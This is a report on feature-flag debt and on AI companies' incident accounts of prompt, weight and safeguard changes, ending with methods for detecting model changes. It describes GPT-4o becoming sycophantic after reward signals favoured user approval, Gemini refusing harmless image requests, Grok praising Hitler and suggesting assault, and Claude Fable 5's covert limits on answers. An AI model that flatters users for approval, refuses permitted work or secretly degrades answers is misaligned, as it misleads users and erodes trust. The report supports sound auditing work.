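Knight left Power Peg on its servers for nine years after it stopped using it. Engineers call leftover flags and the code behind them a form of technical debt, because somebody must eventually remove them or deal with the consequences. *Feature Toggle Dynamics in Large-Scale Systems* (Tërnava, 2026) uses version histories up to August 2025 to measure how this debt builds up in two large open-source projects. The projects are Kubernetes, which manages programs across many machines, and GitLab, a platform for software development.

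| | Kubernetes | GitLab |
|---|---|---|
| Period with flags | 8 years 7 months | 5 years 1 month |
| Flags added | 603 | 3,442 |
| Flags removed | 448 | 3,038 |
| Flags still active | 155 | 403 |
| Median life of a flag | 734 days | 185 days |
| Active flags older than any flag removed so far | 8 | 25 |

Both projects intend these flags to be temporary, but developers add them faster than they remove them. The median lifetimes include flags that were still active, which an average of removed flags would miss. The lifetimes differ largely because Kubernetes releases about every three months and GitLab every month, and in both a flag typically lasts around six releases. The totals for additions and removals are somewhat too high because the method also counted flags that developers had only reordered or rewritten. Two open-source projects with simple on/off flags may not be typical of private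 companies.

The delivery company DoorDash has far more flags, over 56,000, and adds about 2,300 each month, according to *Automating Feature Flag Cleanup at Scale with Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Chandratre and Datar, 2026). In May 2026, 1,659 were stale, meaning roughly that nobody had changed them for 90 days but the code still referred to them. DoorDash estimates that an engineer needs one or two hours to remove each stale flag.

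DoorDash now uses AI agents for this work. The agents produced usable changes for 45 of 50 stale flags, at an average cost of $4.79 and in just under 14 minutes each. Fourteen of the 45 needed minor revisions. The agents first look up each flag's live value, because the default written in the code may differ from what customers get. An engineer confirms the value before the agents edit anything, since cleaning up a flag using the wrong value could change how the product behaves.

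Flags also multiply the number of states a program can be in. With n on/off flags there are 2ⁿ combinations, so ten flags give 1,024. *Discovering Feature Flag Interdependencies in Microsoft Office* (Schröder, Kevic and colleagues, 2022) reports that Office had about 12,000 active flags at the time of the study. That many on/off flags would have 2 to the power of 12,000 combinations, a number with more than 3,600 digits. The paper puts the number of testable combinations at about 72 million, but this counts only pairs of flags and is still too many to test.

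Engineers usually test very few combinations of flags. The software author Martin Fowler recommends testing two, one with the flags the team expects to have on in the next release and one with all flags on. This works if flags rarely affect one another, but Schröder and colleagues found hundreds of interdependent flags in Office and had often seen untested interactions cause trouble.

They traced these dependencies through the logs that Office keeps whenever it checks a flag. If Office checks flag B only when flag A is on, then A probably controls B. Over 90% of the links the method reported were real, so engineers can concentrate their tests on those groups of flags.

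*On the Interaction of Feature Toggles*, a study of five open-source projects, found that 7% of flags interacted with each other and 33% interacted with some other expression in the code. Testing only combinations of flags might miss the second type of interaction. Cloudflare's December outage was closer to that type, because the kill switch failed in combination with one kind of rule.

### Weighing the case for flags

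Google's outage supports the two main arguments for flags, that they limit how widely a change is exposed and let engineers disable it quickly. The red button ended the crashes in most regions within 40 minutes, and a flag might have confined them to a few regions. These four outages don't show how often flags cause harm, because companies rarely publish reports about kill switches that worked.

An emergency switch has to reach every machine quickly to be useful, so a mistake in the switch does too. Operators also use these switches rarely, and mostly under pressure, so bugs in them can survive for years. Hochstein conjectures that once a system is reliable enough, most major incidents involve either someone's attempt to fix a minor problem or unexpected behaviour in a part meant to improve reliability. Cloudflare's December outage fits this well, and so do Facebook's audit tool and self-withdrawing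 DNS servers. Knight's failure doesn't fit because it began as an ordinary product launch, although the botched repair made it worse. Hochstein was unsure whether Google's outage fits.

AI companies have safety controls of this kind too. On 27 February 2026, a configuration change to the filter that screens requests to all of Google's Gemini models triggered a fault with certain requests. Customers got errors for nearly two hours, according to Google Cloud. After the 2025 outage, Google had promised to make Service Control "fail open", letting requests through when a check breaks. If a safety filter failed open, the models would answer unscreened requests.

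Operators could reduce these risks by testing kill switches before they need them, and by sending changes everywhere at once only when a delay would do more harm than a mistake. Turning off Cloudflare's test tool would not have met that standard. Staged rollouts carry risks too. Hochstein wonders whether copying Google's quota data region by region will one day cause an outage because two regions hold different limits for the same customer.

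## AI companies' reports on prompt, default and model changes

CrowdStrike's and Cloudflare's faulty updates crashed machines or produced error pages, so staff knew about the problem within minutes. After a bad change to a chatbot's prompt or weights, the service usually still answers every request, but the answers get worse. The company may need days to notice the problem, and longer to work out which change caused it.

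xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic have each published explanations of such failures, and the safeguard that was missing differs from case to case. Sometimes an employee changed the product without approval. Sometimes the company approved a change but didn't test what it would do to the chatbot's answers. And sometimes the company tested a change for weeks, but its tests didn't measure the thing that went wrong. Tighter control over who can edit a prompt would stop an unapproved edit, but it wouldn't help with a bad change that everybody had approved.

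### Grok's unapproved edits, February and May 2025

Grok is the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. In February 2025, shortly after xAI released its Grok 3 model, users read Grok's system prompt, which xAI left open to view, and found an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation".

According to *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025), xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin said an employee had added the line without asking anyone for confirmation, thinking it would help. He said Musk wasn't involved and xAI reversed the change as soon as people pointed it out. He thought this showed that "the system is working as it should".

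VentureBeat reported that Benjamin De Kraker, a former xAI engineer, publicly asked whether people could change Grok's prompt without review. Babuschkin's account suggests that they could, since he wished the employee had spoken to him first. The open prompt helped outsiders find the line quickly, but only after it had reached users.

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, somebody changed the prompt of Grok's X account to make it give a particular answer on a political topic. Grok began telling users about an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa, whatever they had asked. One user had asked about a picture of a dog and another about a baseball player's statistics, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025).

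xAI called the edit an "unauthorized modification" and said its "existing code review process for prompt changes was circumvented", as Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reported. So by May, xAI had a review process for prompts modelled on the one for code, but it was possible to get a change into live service without going through it. The company promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, to add checks so that employees couldn't edit the prompt without review, and to set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

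Much of this is hard to check from outside. xAI didn't name the person responsible, and Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* noted that the company also didn't say what had happened to the staff involved. The Decoder pointed out that Musk had repeatedly promoted the same claims about South Africa. On 15 May Grok also produced an answer that cast doubt on whether six million Jews had died in the Holocaust, and xAI didn't say whether the same edit caused it.

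The Decoder also reported that after xAI removed the February instruction, Grok's answers about Musk and Trump stayed softer than before. In April tests, Grok no longer named them as leading sources of disinformation, although xAI said the prompt hadn't changed. The Decoder suspected that xAI was also using other controls, such as further training. When someone asked xAI to be open about those controls, Babuschkin replied, "Good point". An ordinary model update might also explain the softer answers. Either way, a company could review every prompt edit and still change its chatbot's politics by another route.

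### Grok's old instructions, July 2025

On 8 July 2025 Grok praised Adolf Hitler on X, called itself "MechaHitler" and gave detailed suggestions for breaking into a user's house and assaulting him. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation. At about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July, xAI had updated code that runs before the model receives a post. The update unexpectedly added old instructions, which xAI no longer meant to use, to the model's input. The change stayed live for 16 hours, until xAI turned off the Grok account's replies.

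To find out which instructions mattered, xAI ran ablations, experiments that remove parts of a system to see what changes. It blamed three lines. One told Grok to speak plainly and not be "afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone, context and language of the post it was answering, and the third told it to reply like a human and keep the conversation engaging. xAI concluded that these lines led Grok to join in when a thread already contained hate speech, but gave no figures from the experiments.

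As at Knight Capital, an update at xAI had revived something the company had retired but never removed, in this case English prose rather than program code.

xAI's head of legal affairs, Lily Lim, gave lawmakers the same account in an August letter that Jewish Insider obtained. She called the episode "a bug, plain and simple", confined to the software that connects Grok to X. xAI had not altered the model's parameters, training data or fine-tuning, she wrote, and other services that used the same model were unaffected.

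The House members who had written to xAI in July asked why an observer shouldn't conclude that the posts reflected biases in the training data and weights. Lim's explanation doesn't really settle that. None of the three lines mentions Jews or Hitler, so the model must already have been capable of producing such posts when a prompt led it to mirror its surroundings. In Google's distinction between an outage's trigger and its root cause, the old instructions were the trigger. Removing them stopped the posts, but the model's tendency to follow them that far existed before and after the episode.

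There was a second possible trigger. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reported that xAI added a line to Grok's public instructions over the 4 July weekend telling it not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims. On 4 July, Musk told users they should notice a difference in Grok's answers. xAI's list of harmful lines contains a similar sentence, but xAI said it came from the old set. Outsiders couldn't easily tell which text the model had received, because a published prompt may differ from the live one.

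The July update appears to have been authorised. xAI called it unintended, apparently meaning that engineers released the code on purpose without knowing it would change the prompt. As far as outsiders can tell, nobody had tested its effect on Grok's answers. Lim wrote that xAI carries out "extensive evaluations" before any update to Grok, but she didn't explain how this one got through. xAI said it later simulated the posts and threads that had triggered the problem, to confirm the repair. A similar test on 7 July might well have caught the problem, provided that it used the full text the live model was receiving.

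The July failure also raises doubts about the promises xAI made in May. xAI said its staff saw the bad answers on the morning of 8 July, but the account kept replying until that afternoon, slow for a company that had promised round-the-clock monitoring. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Hickenlooper, lawmakers asked xAI which checks it had introduced since May. Senator Jacky Rosen, who led a bipartisan letter about the antisemitic posts, later said that xAI had answered none of the letter's questions, according to her office. Representative Tom Suozzi, whose letter Lim did answer, called her response thorough.

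Another group of House Democrats asked whether Musk could alter the version of Grok that the Pentagon was buying under a $200 million contract. Any review process is limited by the company owner's power to authorise whatever he likes.

According to the software developer Willison (2025), xAI changed the prompts of its new Grok 4 model to fix two problems a week after the MechaHitler posts, and this time it posted the details on GitHub. The model has no surname, so when users asked for one, it searched the internet, found the MechaHitler meme and repeated it. When users asked for its opinion, it looked up what Musk or xAI had said.

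### The GPT-4o update, April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, by changing its weights rather than its prompt. The new version was sycophantic, or overly agreeable. It flattered users and, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI makes such updates through further training. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to a prompt, and the training process scores each answer using several reward signals. These measure qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely. The weight of each signal therefore shapes how the finished model behaves.

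For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In an invented example, a frank answer might score 8 on the main signal and 4 on user approval, while a flattering one scores 6 and 9. If only the main signal counts, the frank answer scores higher, 8 to 6. If approval makes up 40% of the total, the flattering answer scores higher, 7.2 to 6.4.

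OpenAI tested the update with offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions in areas such as mathematics, coding and chat. It also ran safety evaluations that could block a release, but these mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. Experienced staff talked to the model in what the company calls "vibe checks". Then OpenAI gave the model to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares two versions on similar groups of people.

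The offline results generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model, but some expert testers said it felt slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although avoiding it was part of the company's published guidelines for model behaviour. OpenAI chose the test results over the testers' impressions and released the update.

*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, a New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), describes a clearer warning than OpenAI did. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told the reporters that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem. Four said that users in the A/B test preferred this version, known internally as HH,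 and were more likely to come back to it daily. If the employees are right, staff had found the fault, but the company had no rule that let their judgement outweigh a good A/B result.

An A/B test on a few users is similar to a canary release, but unlike CrowdStrike's fault, this one didn't crash anything. The test group rated the update well because people enjoy flattery, at least for a while. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. A gradual release only helps if the company measures the right thing at each stage.

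OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it could see that the model was behaving badly, and late that night it changed the system prompt, which was faster than restoring the previous version but only a partial fix. It began restoring that version on Monday, which took about 24 hours because it wanted to keep the service stable.

The late-March version that OpenAI restored was also sycophantic, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. OpenAI kept it because going back further would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote at the time that the last couple of updates had been too sycophantic. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, but HH was live for only a few days, so it can't account for most of them.

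OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems such as hallucination, deception and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B results look good. This matters more than the sycophancy test it also promised, because human judgement might catch faults other than sycophancy, including ones that nobody has thought of measuring. OpenAI also planned an early testing phase for volunteers and said it would announce even subtle updates. It hadn't announced this one in advance because it expected the change to be small.

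A year later, OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) described a milder side effect of the company's reward signals. ChatGPT had let users choose among several personalities, and a reward signal used to train the one called "Nerdy" happened to favour metaphors about goblins and similar creatures. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins.

OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but the habit spread to answers without it. Some of those answers probably went back into later training data, which reinforced the habit. An engineer can limit a feature flag to one group of users, but training a model for one group can change how it talks to everybody, because all users share the same weights. OpenAI had started training its next model, GPT-5.5, before it found the cause, so it added a line to the instructions of Codex, its coding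 tool, to suppress mentions of goblins.

### Claude Code, March and April 2026

In March 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programming with its Claude models, began complaining that its work had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes, which affected different versions of Claude (Sonnet and Opus).

| Change | Released | Reversed or fixed | Models affected |
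|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March | 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Clearing of old reasoning from idle sessions | 26 March | 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Length limits in the system prompt | 16 April | 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

Reasoning effort is a setting for how long the model thinks before it acts. At the "high" setting, Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed to have frozen, so Anthropic made "medium" the default. In its tests, medium had given slightly worse results with much shorter waits on most tasks. Anthropic announced the change inside the program and later made the setting easier to find, but most people stayed on medium. After more complaints, Anthropic reversed the change and called it the wrong tradeoff.

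This case doesn't fit neatly with the others because Anthropic had approved, tested and announced the change and measured its drawbacks, but misjudged how much its customers would mind them. When few people change a default, a company that alters it is in practice deciding for most of its users.

The second change was ordinary program code, and it went through nearly every safeguard that software companies use. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation, so the model has a record of why it made each edit. It also uses a cache, a temporary store that makes repeated requests cheaper and expires after a period of inactivity. If a user came back after more than an hour, the program would have to send everything again at full cost. To save the user money, Anthropic's engineers decided to delete the old reasoning once, at that point.

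Because of a bug, the program deleted the old reasoning on every later turn as well. Claude kept working, but with less and less record of why it had made its choices, so it repeated itself and picked odd tools. The repeated deletions also caused cache misses, which Anthropic believes is why some customers used up their allowances unusually fast.

The change had passed several human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests, automated verification and use by Anthropic's own staff. The bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. Engineers took more than a week to find it. Anthropic later reran its automated code reviewer on the change. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it could read all the relevant code, but Opus 4.6 didn't. Code review and testing catch many faults, but they missed this one, which users then noticed.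 This weakens any simple argument that AI companies would avoid such failures by handling prompts like code.

The third change was a line in the system prompt. Opus 4.7 tends to write at length, so Anthropic told it to use no more than 25 words between tool calls (the steps where it runs a command or edits a file) and to keep final answers under 100 words unless the task needed more. Anthropic tested the prompt internally for several weeks, found no decline in the evaluations it ran, and released it with Opus 4.7 on 16 April.

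While investigating the complaints, staff removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a wider set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the line on 20 April. A drop that small is hard to tell from chance without many test runs. Anthropic also said that the line hurt results in combination with other prompt changes, a problem similar to the untested combinations of feature flags in Microsoft Office.

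Anthropic had begun looking into complaints in early March but at first couldn't distinguish them from the usual variation in feedback. Neither its staff's use of the product nor its evaluations reproduced the problems. Each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a general decline. Anthropic said that specific, reproducible examples from users made the fixes possible.

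Anthropic then promised to run a broad set of evaluations on each model whenever it changes Claude Code's system prompt, and to keep testing the effect of individual lines. Engineers built tools to make prompt changes easier to review and audit. Changes meant for one model should now apply only to that model. Any change that might make the model less capable will go through a waiting period, more evaluations and a gradual rollout. More staff will also use the exact version the public gets.

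These controls resemble those Cloudflare and CrowdStrike adopted for non-code updates. They would probably have helped with the length limits, which caused harm over four days. They might have helped less with the reasoning default, because Anthropic already knew that medium effort gave worse answers.

Some users wanted to hear about prompt changes as they happened. InfoQ (2026) quoted one who thought it deceptive to change the prompt after publishing benchmark results from an older one. Anthropic said it would explain its product decisions on a new X account and on GitHub, but its list of promises didn't include announcing every prompt change.

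### Faults in serving the models

Some declines in a model's quality come from faults in the systems that run it. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) describes three such faults that overlapped at Anthropic in August and early September 2025. A routing error sent some requests to the wrong place and, in the worst hour, affected 16% of requests to Sonnet 4. Misconfigured servers that use Google's chips corrupted some answers from three models. A bug in a compiler, which translates programs into instructions for the chips, affected the smaller Haiku 3.5 model for almost two weeks.

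Of the three, the misconfiguration is most like CrowdStrike's failure, because the fault was in a setting, not the model. But the servers kept running, and Anthropic had to identify the problem from a confusing mixture of complaints. It promised to make its evaluations more sensitive and run them in more places.

OpenAI faced similar complaints about Codex in autumn 2025. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that the Codex team found several smaller problems but no single large cause. The team evaluated two months of prompt changes and concluded that the changes hadn't made Codex worse. The problems it found included slightly poorer results on some older hardware and a bug that made the model switch languages mid-sentence in fewer than 0.25% of sessions.

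To narrow the search, the engineers removed more than 60 feature flags and began removing 80 more. They also moved all OpenAI employees to the setup that customers used. Anthropic promised a similar change the following April. The Codex team had begun the investigation because of users' public reports, as its own usage and main product measures had shown no immediate sign of trouble.

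## Changes that outsiders detected in AI products

Customers' complaints helped Anthropic and OpenAI find faults in their coding tools, but only the companies could trace each fault to its cause, because they held the logs and the history of changes. Outsiders see little more than a product's answers, so they can usually show that something is odd but not prove why. Wrong or suddenly different answers could come from the weights, the system prompt, a filter or some other layer between the user and the model. Grok's February 2025 instruction about Musk and Trump was easy to find because xAI had left the prompt visible.

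### Gemini's images of people, February 2024

In early February 2024 Google added an image generator to its Gemini chatbot. Users soon found that it drew Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings and apparently refused to draw white people (Gizmodo, 2024). The pictures went viral about three weeks after the launch (Fox Business, *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'*). Google stopped Gemini from making images of people on 22 February (Android Central, *Google explains what went wrong with Gemini's AI image generation*). The next day Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, published an apology and explanation, *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*.

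Many observers suspected that a hidden step was rewriting users' prompts. Chatbots that make pictures often combine a language model with a separate image model. When a user types a short request such as "a Viking", the language model expands it into something like "a Viking with a braided beard on the deck of a longship at dawn, oil painting", and the image model draws from that longer text. The user usually sees only the original request and the finished picture.

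Companies have a language model rewrite users' image prompts partly because image models produce better pictures from detailed descriptions. Rewriting also lets a company correct the image model's biases. A model trained on pictures from the web may draw nearly every doctor as a white man, so the company can instruct the language model to vary people's ethnicity and sex when the user hasn't specified them. That works for "a doctor" but not for "a German soldier in 1943", where the setting already implies what the person should look like.

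Users had seen only Gemini's pictures and refusals. Margaret Mitchell, a former co-leader of Google's AI ethics team, told the Washington Post at the time that Google might have been adding terms for ethnic diversity to prompts. She also suggested that Gemini might have been generating more pictures than it displayed and favouring those that showed people with darker skin. Both methods could produce the same pictures of Vikings, so users couldn't tell from the pictures alone which one Google used.

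Google's explanation also left unclear whether the problem came from the model's weights or its instructions. Engadget's *Google explains why Gemini's image generation feature overcorrected for diversity* quotes the two causes Raghavan gave. Google had tried to make the people in the pictures varied but hadn't allowed for "cases that should clearly not show a range", and the model had become "way more cautious" than Google intended, so it refused harmless requests. Raghavan wrote that Google had "tuned" the feature. Michigan Public (2024) took this to mean fine-tuning, which is further training that changes a model's weights, but a company can also tune a product by editing its instructions.

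Thurrott, a technology news site, quotes Google as saying it had built the feature on top of a model called Imagen 2 and that the Gemini app was separate from its underlying models. So the fault could have been in a layer above the image model. Prompt rewriting is a good explanation for the Vikings but a weaker one for the refusals, since rewriting a request changes the picture, whereas a refusal means that a model or filter declined the request.

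The faults came with a new feature, so it isn't clear that an update made a working product worse. Raghavan said the model had grown more cautious over time, but he didn't say whether this happened before or after the launch. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, promised staff better launch processes, more thorough evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a product misbehave.

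In late February Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he expected the feature to return within a few weeks. Google announced its return on 28 August, six months after the pause, with a newer image model, Imagen 3. Paying users got it first, and Google still blocked photorealistic pictures of identifiable people and any pictures of children. Google could turn the feature off in a day, but it had no earlier version that made acceptable pictures of people to go back to.

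OpenAI's image model DALL·E 3 also rewrote prompts, and developers who used it through OpenAI's programming interface, or API, couldn't turn the rewriting off. But OpenAI returned the rewritten text with each picture, in a field called "revised_prompt". A developer who asked for a Viking and got an unexpected picture could check whether the odd detail came from the rewriting or from the image model, while Gemini's users could only guess. The field didn't show the instructions that guided the rewriting.

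### Claude Fable 5's hidden safeguard, June 2026

People noticed strange pictures from Gemini and then looked for a hidden layer, whereas they read about Claude Fable 5's hidden layer before anyone had publicly shown its effects.

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which only vetted partners could use, but with safety classifiers added to make it suitable for the public. If a classifier detected a risky request about cybersecurity or biology, the older and less capable Opus 4.8 answered instead, and the user saw a notice.

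Anthropic handled requests about building the most advanced language models differently. Its original description, quoted by Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, stated that these safeguards "will not be visible to the user". Fable 5 would still answer, but Anthropic would make the answer less useful by one of several methods:

- Prompt modification changes the text that the model receives.
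- Steering vectors are sets of numbers that an operator adds to a model's internal calculations as it runs, to push its answers in a chosen direction.
- Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small set of extra or selected weights and leaves most of the model alone.

All of these can change what a customer gets without changing the model's name. Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, mostly from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

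Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that Anthropic described the covert limits in a paragraph on page 13 of the system card, a long document about a new model's tests and safeguards. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) describes a backlash within hours of the release. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the policy "anti-science". Jeremy Howard, who runs the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried. The critics relied on Anthropic's own description, and none of the people Goldman quotes had measured a weakened answer.

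In its *System Card* (2026), Anthropic wrote that it limited these requests because it was worried about speeding up other AI developers who might lack adequate safeguards, although it was uncertain how serious this risk was. It had a different reason for hiding the limits. The limits targeted work such as designing AI chips and building the systems that train very large models, and Anthropic said most AI research should be unaffected.

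Anthropic's developer account explained the secrecy in a statement that Willison (2026) quotes in full in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. Anthropic said that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. It could target an invisible one more narrowly and release it quickly "with very few false positives" (harmless requests wrongly flagged).

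The first part of this argument is sound, because someone who can see each refusal can keep rewording a request until one version gets through. But hiding the safeguard also stops wrongly flagged customers from noticing and complaining, and in April Anthropic had said that users' reproducible examples made its Claude Code fixes possible. Customers couldn't check the claim about false positives, because they couldn't tell which of their requests Anthropic had flagged.

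By 10 June Anthropic had changed its mind. It apologised and said it had made "the wrong tradeoff", as it had said two months earlier about Claude Code's lower default reasoning effort. Flagged requests would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8. The API blocks flagged requests by default and returns a reason, but developers can choose automatic fallback. A spokesperson told Goldman that users might see more false positives while Anthropic refined the classifiers. Willison welcomed the visibility but wanted Anthropic to drop this category of restriction entirely, which it didn't do.

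Anthropic revised the system card on 11 June and noted the change at the front. The revision replaced the original description of the safeguard, so the first wording is now easiest to find in quotations by critics and journalists. In the revised card, Anthropic still says that early prototypes of the safeguard caused repeated reasoning failures in the model, which it tracked as a possible sign of distress. It found no increase in these failures with the version it launched.

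Visible fallbacks also make a classifier's effect easier to measure. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 have identical weights, but on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of programming tasks, Mythos 5 scored 88.0% and Fable 5 scored 84.3%. Anthropic reports that 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts triggered a safety refusal and continued with Opus 4.8, so the safeguards probably account for most of the gap. Someone who saw only the lower score might have concluded that Anthropic had released a weaker model.

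Classifiers can also change after a model's release. An Anthropic help page describes which requests may fall back in Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1, and gives 6 August 2026 as the date of one update to the biology classifier.

### America.gov, September 2026

On 29 September 2026 President Trump launched America.gov, a website with an AI chatbot that answers questions about the US government. The chatbot runs on Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. Journalists quickly found that it contradicted his false claim that he won the 2020 election. The chatbot then began refusing some political questions.

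The Associated Press noticed the change first. *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020* (Weissert, 2026) reported that the chatbot's answers began to change while Trump was still speaking at the launch. The Straits Times carried an AFP report, *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026), for which the news agency asked the chatbot the same question on two days. *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020* (Lotz, 2026) gives the fullest set of comparisons, based on tests by Lotz's colleagues at Axios from several places.

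| When | Who reported it | What the chatbot did |
|---|---|---|
| 29 September, at first | Weissert | Answered that official sources don't show that widespread fraud changed the 2020 result |
| 29 September, during Trump's speech | Weissert | Declined "political questions", including whether Trump had been impeached |
| 30 September, about 9:15 a.m. | Lotz | Refused to name the 2020 winner; gave similar replies about the Capitol attack and Obama's birthplace |
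| 30 September | Lotz | Told a colleague in Arkansas that Biden had won |
| 30 September | The Straits Times | Refused the question about voter fraud that it had answered the day before, but still rejected Trump's claim about record inflation |
| 30 September, by late afternoon | Lotz | Gave Lotz answers like those from the launch again |

The refusals were real, but they didn't affect everybody and didn't last for Lotz. Some headlines went further and said that the White House had made the chatbot stop answering. The White House neither confirmed nor denied this. It said that America.gov "will continue to be updated" to give Americans the most accurate and reliable federal information. Lotz asked the General Services Administration about the chatbot's guardrails, but the agency didn't immediately respond, and the chatbot wouldn't share its instructions.

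Staff could have changed the behaviour by editing the system prompt or adjusting a filter. David Nesting, a former deputy chief information officer at the government's personnel office, suggested several harmless explanations to Lotz. The questions might be close to the model's threshold for being too political, so the result could vary by chance. Gemini and Grok might also handle them differently. The site also stores some answers for up to two hours and may give them to later users.

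Stored answers can't fully explain the refusals, because something must have produced the first refusal before the site could repeat it. They might explain why different users got different answers for a while after a change. Chance could explain the variation between Axios colleagues, but an edit to the instructions better explains why the Associated Press got answers first and then refusals on several topics during one speech. The original answers later returned, which could mean that somebody reversed the edit or that there was never one. Rumman Chowdhury, who leads the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, thought that chance could be the cause, but that the guardrails could also be steering answers towards what the president or his party wants.

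### Measuring whether a model has changed

Getting different answers from a chatbot to the same question on two days is weak evidence that somebody changed it, because language models usually generate text partly at random. If a chatbot refuses a question half the time, it will answer on the first day and refuse on the second in a quarter of two-day comparisons, even if nothing has changed. Researchers deal with this by asking many questions many times.

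*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the same tasks, including mathematics, programming and sensitive questions. In the first edition of the paper, GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, and the share of its programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%. Many users took these results as proof of their impression that GPT-4 was getting worse.

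The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied within days in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023). All the numbers in the mathematics test were prime, so a model could score 100% by always answering "prime". When they tried composite numbers, which aren't prime, they concluded that GPT-4 had mostly switched from guessing "prime" to guessing "composite". In the programming test, the June version put formatting marks around its code, which stopped it from running directly, but the test didn't check whether the code itself was correct.

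They argued that the paper had confused capability, which is what a model can do with suitable prompting, with behaviour, which is what it does with a particular prompt. Further training can easily change a model's behaviour without removing the capability. Chen and colleagues later added composite numbers to their test and still found that accuracy fell from 84% to 51%, about the level of guessing. They attributed part of the drop to the June version being less likely to follow an instruction to reason step by step.

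Narayanan and Kapoor were right that the first results didn't show GPT-4 had lost ability. But they also pointed out that customers depend on the model's behaviour. If a company's software automatically runs code that GPT-4 writes, a few new formatting marks can break the software, however good the code is. The change the paper found wasn't secret, since OpenAI had released both versions under separate dates.

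More recent work asks a narrower question: does an API still serve the same model? Gao, Liang and Guestrin, in *Model Equality Testing* (published at a 2025 conference), treat this as a comparison between two samples of text. One comes from the API and the other from a trusted copy of the model. The auditor uses a rule that scores how alike any two answers to the same prompt are, for example by counting the positions where they have the same character. The test then combines three averages:

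difference = (average similarity within the API's answers) + (average similarity within the trusted answers) − 2 × (average similarity between the two groups)

If both samples come from the same model, answers are about as similar across the groups as within them, and the difference is close to zero. If the average similarity is 40 within each group but only 30 between them, the difference is 40 + 40 − 2 × 30 = 20. To check whether a difference of 20 could be due to chance, the auditor can pool the answers, then repeatedly split them at random into two new groups and recalculate the difference. If random splits almost never reach 20, the models probably differ.

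With about ten answers per prompt, the test typically caught around 77% of the changes that the researchers had deliberately made, such as further training or compressing the weights to save money. They then tested 31 services that offered Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, using Meta's published weights to run trusted copies for comparison. Eleven of the services gave answers that differed statistically from those of Meta's weights. That doesn't show that the 11 were worse, or that any provider meant to mislead its customers.

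Few people would pay to repeat such tests every day on many services. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin et al., 2025) describes a cheaper method. A model assigns a probability to each candidate for the next token (a word or part of one), and some APIs report these numbers. The researchers repeatedly request a single token, average the reported values and compare the averages with earlier ones. They could detect a change as small as one step of further training, at about a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods. The method only works where the provider reveals the probabilities, and it also flags changes too small for any user to notice.

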